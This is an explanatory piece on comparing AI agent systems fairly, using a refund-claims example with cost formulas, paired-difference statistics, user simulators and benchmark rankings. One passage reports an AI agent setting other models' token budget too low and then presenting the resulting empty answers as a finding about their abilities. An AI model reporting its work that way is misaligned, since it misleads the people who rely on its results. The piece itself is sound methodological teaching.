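Suppose two vendors each offer the refund shop a complete system. System A decides every claim itself, while System B decides most of them and passes the rest to the payments officer. Usage records from shops that already run the two systems wouldn't show which is better, because those shops also have different customers, claims and officers. The refund shop has to try both systems itself and decide beforehand what may differ between the trials.

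### What to hold fixed

Both systems should receive the same claims, and each run should start from a fresh copy of the shop's database. Otherwise, if System A refunds a claim in the morning, System B will refuse the same claim in the afternoon because it has already been paid. If the payment tool times out on claim 37 for one system, it should do the same for the other.

The choice of claims must not depend on how either system performed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. That makes sense for tracking what AI can't do yet, but in a comparison it removes a task on which Fable may have outperformed other systems.

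Whether to hold the scaffold fixed depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. When OpenAI tested how often GPT-6 Astra and other models caused unintended harm on a computer, it ran them all in one generic scaffold "for a fair comparison". This setup left out the protections that OpenAI's customers normally get, and Astra did even better with them. A generic scaffold is right for comparing models, but the refund shop is buying a whole system, so it should test the version it would receive from each vendor, including the vendor's own scaffold.

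Both systems should have the same budget limit. Systems with equal token budgets can still use different amounts of computing, as in the comparison of agent teams, so the shop should also record what each system spends per claim. A limit that is too low also causes errors. When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by separately counting the runs that hit the limit.

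The officer should have the same instructions and the same access to records in both trials. A link to the policy page in System B's approval prompt is part of System B, but a warning from her manager about missing limits just before she tries System B is outside help that makes the comparison unfair. She also learns as she works, so once she has looked up the coffee machine limit for System A, she will already know it when she reviews the same claim with System B. She should therefore see each claim only once, with the system chosen at random. If there are two officers, the shop can swap the systems for the second officer, so that each claim is reviewed once with each system.

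### One hundred refund claims

Suppose the shop runs both systems on 100 past claims. System A acts on all of them and gets 20 wrong. System B acts on 75, gets 5 of those wrong, and escalates the other 25. It also records what it would have decided on those 25, and 15 of these decisions would have been wrong.

The systems are equally good at deciding refunds, because each makes 20 wrong decisions when nobody helps. System B is better only at knowing which decisions to doubt. An endpoint score can hide this or exaggerate it:

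- If the test counts every escalation as a failure, System A wins by 80% to 70%.
- If the test supplies the right answer to every escalation, System B wins by 95% to 80%.

Assigning penalties to reviews and errors gives a better comparison. Suppose each review has a penalty of 1 and each error a penalty of 4. An agent should then hand over any decision it is less than 75% sure of. System A's 20 errors give it a total penalty of 20 × 4 = 80. If the officer catches every error in the decisions reviewed, System B's total is 45, with 25 for the reviews and 5 × 4 = 20 for its own errors.

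If she catches only a share r of the 15 faulty decisions, the others go through and cost 4 each:

cost of B = 25 + 20 + 15 × 4 × (1 − r) = 105 − 60r

This equals 80 when r = 25/60, or about 42%. Below that catch rate, System B costs more than System A, although neither system has changed.

One might object that System B gets the officer's help and System A doesn't. The table therefore adds a version in which she reviews 25 of System A's decisions chosen at random, of which 5 would be wrong on average:

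| Officer's catch rate | A alone | A with 25 random reviews | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 85 | 45 |
| 80% | 80 | 89 | 57 |
| 60% | 80 | 93 | 69 |
| 42% | 80 | 97 | 80 |
| 14% | 80 | 102 | 97 |
| 0% | 80 | 105 | 105 |

Random reviews never pay for themselves here, because even a perfect reviewer saves only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per review. For the same amount of her time, System B is cheaper whenever she catches anything. The 42% is therefore the catch rate above which her reviews are worth having. If her catch rate is lower, the shop could keep System B and let it act on its doubtful decisions without her review, which would cost the same 80 as System A.

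The break-even point also moves with the prices. In general it is

r* = (claims escalated × cost of a review) / (faulty decisions among them × cost of an error)

In the earlier examples, the officer's time costs $4 and a wrong payment costs $50. At those prices, r* is 100/750, or 13.3%. Anthropic's testers stopped just over that share of dangerous commands, 13.6%.

Her false alarms also affect the comparison. If she wrongly refuses one of the 10 sound claims that System B escalates, and that refusal counts as much as any other error, the original break-even point rises from 42% to 48%.

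The shop should measure her catch rate separately for each system. Faults make up 60% of the claims that System B sends her but only 20% of a random sample, and people miss more faults when faults are rare. System B may also pick out claims that are hard for both it and her. The planted claims used to measure her catch rate should reach her through each system's own prompts, mixed in with the claims that system normally sends.

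### Pairing claims and repeating runs

System B's saving of 35 comes from only 100 claims, so part of it could be luck. Running both systems on the same claims makes the estimate more precise, because a hard claim raises the cost of both.

Suppose the 20 claims that System A gets wrong are the same ones that System B gets wrong or would have got wrong. With a perfect reviewer, subtracting B's cost from A's on each claim gives

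- 3 on the 15 claims where the officer prevents an error,
- −1 on the 10 sound claims that she reviews needlessly,
- 0 on the other 75.

These differences have a standard deviation of 1.16. The 95% margin on their total is 1.96 × 1.16 × √100, or about 23, so the saving is 35 ± 23. If each system had handled its own random 100 claims with the same results, the margin would be ±36 and the saving could be zero. Pairing narrows the margin less when the systems fail on different claims.

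The officer's catch rate is also uncertain. Across the earlier range of 46% to 74%, based on 30 catches in 50 planted faults, System B's expected cost is between 61 and 77. That is still below 80, so the shop could choose System B without knowing her exact catch rate, provided the counts of 5, 25 and 15 would be similar on other claims.

An agent can also handle the same claim differently on different days, so each system should attempt each claim several times. But five runs of 100 claims aren't 500 independent results, because all five runs of a claim may fail for the same reason, such as a policy page with a blank where the limit should be.

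Let n be the number of claims, m the runs per claim, p the success rate, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same claim. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / (nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

For n = 100, p = 80% and ρ = 0.6:

| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 claims, one run each | ±7.8 points |
| 100 claims, five runs each | ±6.5 points |
| 100 claims, any number of runs | at least ±6.1 points |
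| 500 different claims, one run each | ±3.5 points |

An evaluator who treated the five runs as independent would report ±3.5 points instead of ±6.5. Instead of using the formula, the evaluator can average each system's runs on a claim, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the spread of the 100 differences. Resampling whole claims with all their runs also works. A few runs are enough to find the claims that a system gets right only sometimes, and after that, adding claims is more useful than adding runs.

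Public rankings seldom provide the paired differences. *APEX Benchmarks*, the company Mercor's ranking of agents on professional work, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7, Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ± 4.9 and Fable 5.1 at 68.6% ± 4.9. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus could easily be luck. The intervals for Sonnet and Fable also overlap, but the two may still differ. If these are independent 95% margins, Sonnet's lead over Fable is 6.9 ± 6.8 points, which just excludes zero. All the models presumably attempted the same tasks, so a paired calculation could give a narrower margin.

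### Simulated people and real ones

Repeating every claim five times with a real customer and a real officer would take months, so most tests use another LLM to play the person.

A simulator makes the person's part repeatable. The simulated person in HiL-Bench gives every agent the same stored answers, and Trinh and colleagues chose an open-weight model for the role so that other researchers could run the same test later. A company's model may become unavailable. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, in *Lost in Simulation*, but it had been withdrawn in October 2025.

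A fair comparison requires the same simulator for every system. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. With only three runs each, the 8.9-point difference has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so its size is uncertain. Still, changing the customer model could easily affect the score more than a real difference between two agents would.

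Collaborative Gym, a platform for testing people and agents as teams, has a simulated and a real condition. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary of its results, collaboration improved performance in both. Communication problems made the work take more steps in the simulated condition, and 65% of cases in the real condition contained communication errors. The improvement in both conditions doesn't establish that simulated and real people misunderstand agents in the same ways.

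*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger one, in which 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

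This may be because simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while real ones gave a few words and waited for a question. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. GPT-4o was also twice as likely to change its approach, whereas a real customer might complain.

A simulator can get the success rate nearly right and still behave unlike a customer. Zhou and colleagues compared success rates at five levels of task difficulty. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points on average, and GPT-4o as the simulator differed from people by 9.6. On communication style, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people, while people scored 87.4 against each other. Four simulators trained to imitate users made the agent less successful than real people did. The researchers attribute this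 to the simulators' trouble following their role instructions, so a simulator that lowers the agent's success rate isn't necessarily more realistic.

In a small trial of 50 tasks, the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like the people they had studied. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Real customers can also judge the service, but their judgment can't replace a check of the database. People considered the task a success in about 67% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had passed, and in 71% of those it had failed. Part of this disagreement comes from faulty tasks and a check that accepts only one final state, but the customers also couldn't see the database. A customer who gets $180 when the limit is $150 has no reason to complain, so the shop needs both measures.

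Real customers also differ from one another. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries attempt 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by the agent's success rate over five runs with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent averaged 50.6%, but only because errors at the separate levels cancelled out. Its success rate at each level differed from the simulated rate by 11.7 points on average. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the average difference was 20.3 points.

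Some of the error at individual levels comes from the method. If the agent failed a task in all five runs with the simulator, its success rate with people could only be the same or higher, and some of those tasks probably failed every time through bad luck. The agent's 31% success rate at that level with American participants therefore overstates the simulator's error. Luck is a weaker explanation for the fourth level, where success fell from 60% with the simulator to 39% with people. It can't explain the gap between the two groups of speakers, which remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

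Neither study had people compare two agents, so they don't show that a simulator would give the worse agent the higher score. If a simulator raised both scores equally, the shop could ignore the inflation, but equal inflation seems unlikely when System B's strength is asking questions. When a simulated customer states everything in her first message, System B has little to ask and loses its advantage.

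A simulated officer creates the opposite bias. If she always knows the answer, her catch rate is 100%, the rate in the cost table that most favours System B. The shop can still use her to count how many claims System B escalates and how many of those it would have got wrong, but it has to measure the catch rate with the real officer and put that rate into the formula.

Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking changes. The refund shop could run all 100 claims with simulated customers and have staff play the customers in 30 of them. Thirty claims are too few to confirm a small difference, but they might show that System B wins only when customers volunteer all the details.

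### Rankings that change with the conditions

Suppose System A gets 95% of complete claims right but only 40% of those with a missing fact, while System B gets 90% and 80%. System B is better overall once more than 11% of claims have a missing fact. Two shops could therefore test the same systems carefully and reach opposite conclusions because one receives more claims with missing facts than the other.

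Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, looked for such reversals in a game. The agent has to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 25 squares around it, and some of those may be wrong. Its moves sometimes fail, the rules shift every 25 steps, and after 100 steps its own actions become less reliable. It can spend energy to see further or to reveal a hidden square. Five models played 50 games on each size of grid:

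| Model | Won, 6×6 | Won, 8×8 | Won, 10×10 | Steps per win, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | – |

Gemini 3 Pro wins most often on the small and large grids, and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take this as evidence that different models suit different conditions. But Flash's 14-point lead on the middle grid has a margin of error of about ±18 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. If all the models played the same 50 maps, a paired analysis of the games might show whether it was.

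The ranking also depends on the measure. On the large grid, GPT-5 mini needs half as many steps as GPT-5.2 and wins slightly more often. Its low step count could be misleading, however, because the average covers only games the model won, so a model that wins only when the keys are nearby will look fast. The most reliable finding in the table is that Qwen3 can't play this game.

In a more recent example, Epoch's graders scored current models' work by hand against the standard for a human employee. Each score is the percentage of requirements the work meets. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a gap between their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

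A combined index can hide differences between kinds of work. Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index as it stood then, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In the October round, models also did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. Benchmarks tend to favour clearly defined tasks because a program can grade them.

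Another broad test ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, while Epoch chose tasks that its own staff do. Both choices are reasonable, but neither set of tasks resembles a queue of refund claims.

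The 17-point gap could be noise, because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin on an average over 11 tasks is about ±17 points. The gap is probably more than noise if it appeared on most of the tasks, but the average alone doesn't show whether it did.

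None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. A company that wanted to stop checking the work would have to reject both of the leading models. If the company keeps a reviewer, a higher score probably means fewer corrections, but only if the reviewer finds the remaining faults.

### Choosing a method

No single test covers everything the shop wants to know about the two systems. Each of the main methods reveals one kind of behaviour and misses others:

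| Method | Behaviour it reveals | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint score | Whether the right customer got the right amount | Low: one automatic check per run | A lucky guess scores the same as a verified answer |
| Trace labels | Which step went wrong, and how | Medium: people label a sample, then a model labels the rest | Annotators disagree about where a failure began |
| Checkpoint confidence | Whether the agent's stated confidence gives warning of a failure | Low: one question per checkpoint and one verdict per run | A high risk doesn't show that stepping in would help |
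| Withheld information | Whether the agent notices a gap and asks about it | High: experts must create each gap and its answer | If every task has a gap, the test can't show how the agent handles complete ones |
| Planted fault | How far an error spreads, and whether a check or a person stops it | Medium: needs a copy of the system that can't do harm | Covers only the faults that the tester thought of |
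| Swapped handoff | Whether a different note changes what the next agent does | Medium: the later stages run again for each version | Doesn't show why the first agent wrote a bad note |
| User study | Whether people catch errors, how quickly, and how sure they are | High: many hours of people's time | Sessions are short and mistakes have few consequences |
| Usage records | How people supervise agents over months of real work | Low for the company that holds them | Nobody knows the right answers |

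The shop can use an expensive scoring method on a small sample to check a cheap one. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI agents, scored agents' work on 18 real software issues both with the original developers' tests and by manual review. When comparing two systems, the shop can check whether the two scores disagree equally often for both. If the automatic check passes one in 20 of System A's bad refunds and one in five of System B's, it is biased towards System B, and running it on thousands more claims won't remove that bias.

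Two methods can also supply each other's missing numbers. Planted faults and known sound claims provide the officer's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which usage records lack. Rearranging the earlier formula for refusals then gives

share faulty = (share refused − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If she refuses 3% of payments, catches 80% of planted faults and stops 1% of sound claims, then about 2.5% of payments are faulty, and she misses about 50 faulty ones in every 10,000 payments. These estimates are sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If she stopped 2% of sound claims, the estimated share of faulty payments would fall to 1.3%, and she would miss only about 26 in every 10,000 payments. The shop would need to test her on many hundreds of sound claims to tell a 1% false-alarm rate from a 2% one.
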